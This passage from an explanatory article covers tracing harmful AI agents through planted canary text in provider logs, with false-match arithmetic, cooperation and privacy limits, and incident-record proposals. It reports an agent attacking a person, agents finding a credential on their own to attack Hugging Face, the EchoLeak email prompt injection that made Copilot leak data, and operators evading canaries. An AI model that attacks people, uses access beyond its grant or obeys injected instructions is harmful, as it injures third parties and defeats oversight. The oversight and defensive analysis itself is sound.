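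Chocron and colleagues also tested operators who tried to remove the canaries. Exact-text canaries don't reliably survive such attempts. With five meaning-based canaries, one type of attempt reduced detection to 94% for web pages, 71% for security challenges and 19% for conversations, but it also made the agents worse at their work. In separate runs with more canaries, the security agent's success rate fell by more than half.

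MJ Rathbun's operator apparently paid little attention to what the agent read, so a random code in a GitHub comment might have been enough to trace the agent. But other people's AI tools were reading the same pages, and Shambaugh had asked several chatbots to research the affair. A provider that searched for the code would have had to distinguish the agent's session from those of journalists, curious readers and perhaps Shambaugh. It could have done so by checking which session had replied as crabby-rathbun.

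### Ten innocent candidates in a million

Suppose that a million sessions were active during the search window, that one of them was the harmful agent, and that the search wrongly matches only one innocent session in 100,000. The expected number of innocent matches is then

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 10$$

If the search also finds the real agent, there are eleven candidates, and each has about a 9% chance of being the right one. A provider that suspended all eleven accounts would probably punish ten innocent customers. Most of the matches are wrong even though the search wrongly matches only 0.001% of innocent sessions.

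None of the meaning-based tests in the table came close to an error rate of one in 100,000. Across a million sessions, the best would produce about 2,000 innocent matches and the worst about 106,000. These rates may not hold for a real provider's log, which contains a much wider mix of material, but nobody has published a test on such a log.

One reason the error rates are so high is that the properties tend to occur together. In the security test, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 of its 28 properties in an unmarked session, or 22.5%. If each property occurred independently at that rate, an unmarked session would contain all seven planted properties with a probability of

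$$0.225^7 \approx 0.00003$$

Multiplying the individual rates together gives three in 100,000, but the measured rate was 1.8%, about 600 times higher. A session that contains a few of the properties is evidently much more likely than average to contain the rest, so an authority that relied on the multiplied figure would be far too confident in a match.

The authority can reduce the number of innocent matches by narrowing the window. If only 10,000 sessions were active, an error rate of 0.2% would produce about 20 innocent matches. The authority could also repeat the test with new canaries and look for accounts that match both times. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, an innocent session would have a 0.0004% chance of matching both times. But at a detection rate of 79%, the authority would detect the real agent both times in only 62% of cases.

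Repeating the test helps less when some accounts are very busy. Suppose a reseller has 1,000 sessions active in each window. At an error rate of 0.2%, the reseller has about an 86% chance of at least one false match in each round, so it will probably appear in both rounds even if it has no connection to the harmful agent. The provider should therefore consider how many sessions each account had before treating repeated matches as suspicious.

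Staff can also read the candidate sessions. A session that contains the agent's username and the text of its latest comment is almost certainly the right one. Reading eleven sessions is reasonable, but reading 2,000 would expose the private work of many innocent people. Chocron and colleagues present the matches as a shortlist for review and recommend choosing a threshold based on the consequences of a mistake.

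Exact-text canaries mostly avoid this problem, because an unrelated session is extremely unlikely to contain a long random identifier by chance. An authority should probably try an exact-text canary first, and use meaning-based ones only if the operator seems to be filtering what the agent reads.

### What the search depends on

A canary planted after an incident works only if the agent is still reading. MJ Rathbun was active for days after the attack, so an authority would have had time to plant one. An agent that broke into a network and then stopped would never read it. But the protocol also allows the provider to search for any sufficiently long text that the agent has already read, as long as it is unique within the window. A website that prints a random number on each page it serves, and records which visitor got which number, would already have canaries in place when something went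 wrong.

Even this fails if the page never reaches the model. The overloaded shop could put a canary on every page, but if a script fetched the pages without passing them to the model, no canary would appear in the provider's log. The shop would have to hope that the agent occasionally passed a page to the model.

The protocol also depends on providers' cooperation. The authority usually doesn't know which provider to ask, so it has to ask them all, including companies abroad that host open-weight models. If no provider finds a match, the agent may be running on a private machine, or it may never have read the canary. A provider may also have refused to search or searched only its customers' sessions. A search limited to customers would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were OpenAI's own test agents.

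Providers may have good reasons to refuse canary searches. Such a search is a narrow form of the "reverse prompt warrant" that worries Pfefferkorn. OpenAI also requires government requests to identify an account unambiguously, which a canary alone doesn't do. Unless a law requires such searches, OpenAI might need to change that policy before it could take part.

The provider must also still have the text. Ordinary deletion after 30 days matters less here than for a victim who discovers an attack late, because the authority knows when the agent read the canary and can send its request the same day. But if the customer has a zero-retention contract, there may be nothing to search. For meaning-based canaries, the provider could classify the model's internal activity instead of searching text, but it would have to store that data for a short time.

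The authority also has to be honest. A government could place a canary on an opposition newspaper's website and ask providers which accounts' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues want providers to verify who is asking, accept only requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and keep records for audit. These safeguards would help against a police officer who abuses the system, but much less where the government can order the provider to comply.

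Even a successful search may lead only to a reseller, or to the victim of a stolen key.

### Records that explain what the agent did

Finding the session doesn't necessarily explain the harm. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep records to help investigators work out whether an agent went wrong because of its design, the circumstances it was working in, or a mistake in how it understood or carried out a task. They say a company should include some information in an incident report, and keep more sensitive material to provide on request.

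| Subject | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Full inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times, locations, and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and version, public documentation, settings that aren't sensitive | Training and design documents, and a history of changes |
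| Tools | What each tool is and what it lets the agent do | What the agent did with it, how it got access, and any errors |

Some of these records would also help decide who is responsible. A record of how the agent got access to a tool could show whether the operator supplied a credential or the agent found one by itself, as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face. A history of changes to MJ Rathbun's personality file could have shown whether the operator or the agent added the file's more combative lines.

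Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the employee doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. If someone had used it in an attack, tracing the session would have led to an innocent employee. To find the source of the instructions, an investigator would need the email, the prompts the assistant built from it and the assistant's output.

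The identifiers in these logs are anonymised because the purpose is to find causes, not to name operators. If the provider kept a separate record of which account each identifier belonged to, a canary search could still lead to the account, and the log could then help explain what happened. Storing everything would put a lot of private material at risk, and Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that privacy law and confidentiality agreements may prevent companies from keeping or sharing some of it.

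They also concede that their scheme relies mostly on companies adopting it voluntarily, and that organisations have no dedicated, secure system for sharing such records with each other. An individual who runs an agent at home is even less likely to follow the scheme. MJ Rathbun's operator had most of the records that would have explained the attack, but deleted the machine.

The providers' copies might have lasted a little longer. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest longer storage for agents in riskier settings, such as those that make purchases or help with financial decisions. A coding agent with a blog might not have seemed risky enough for that. Its providers could have extended storage after the attack only if they had known the agent was using their models.
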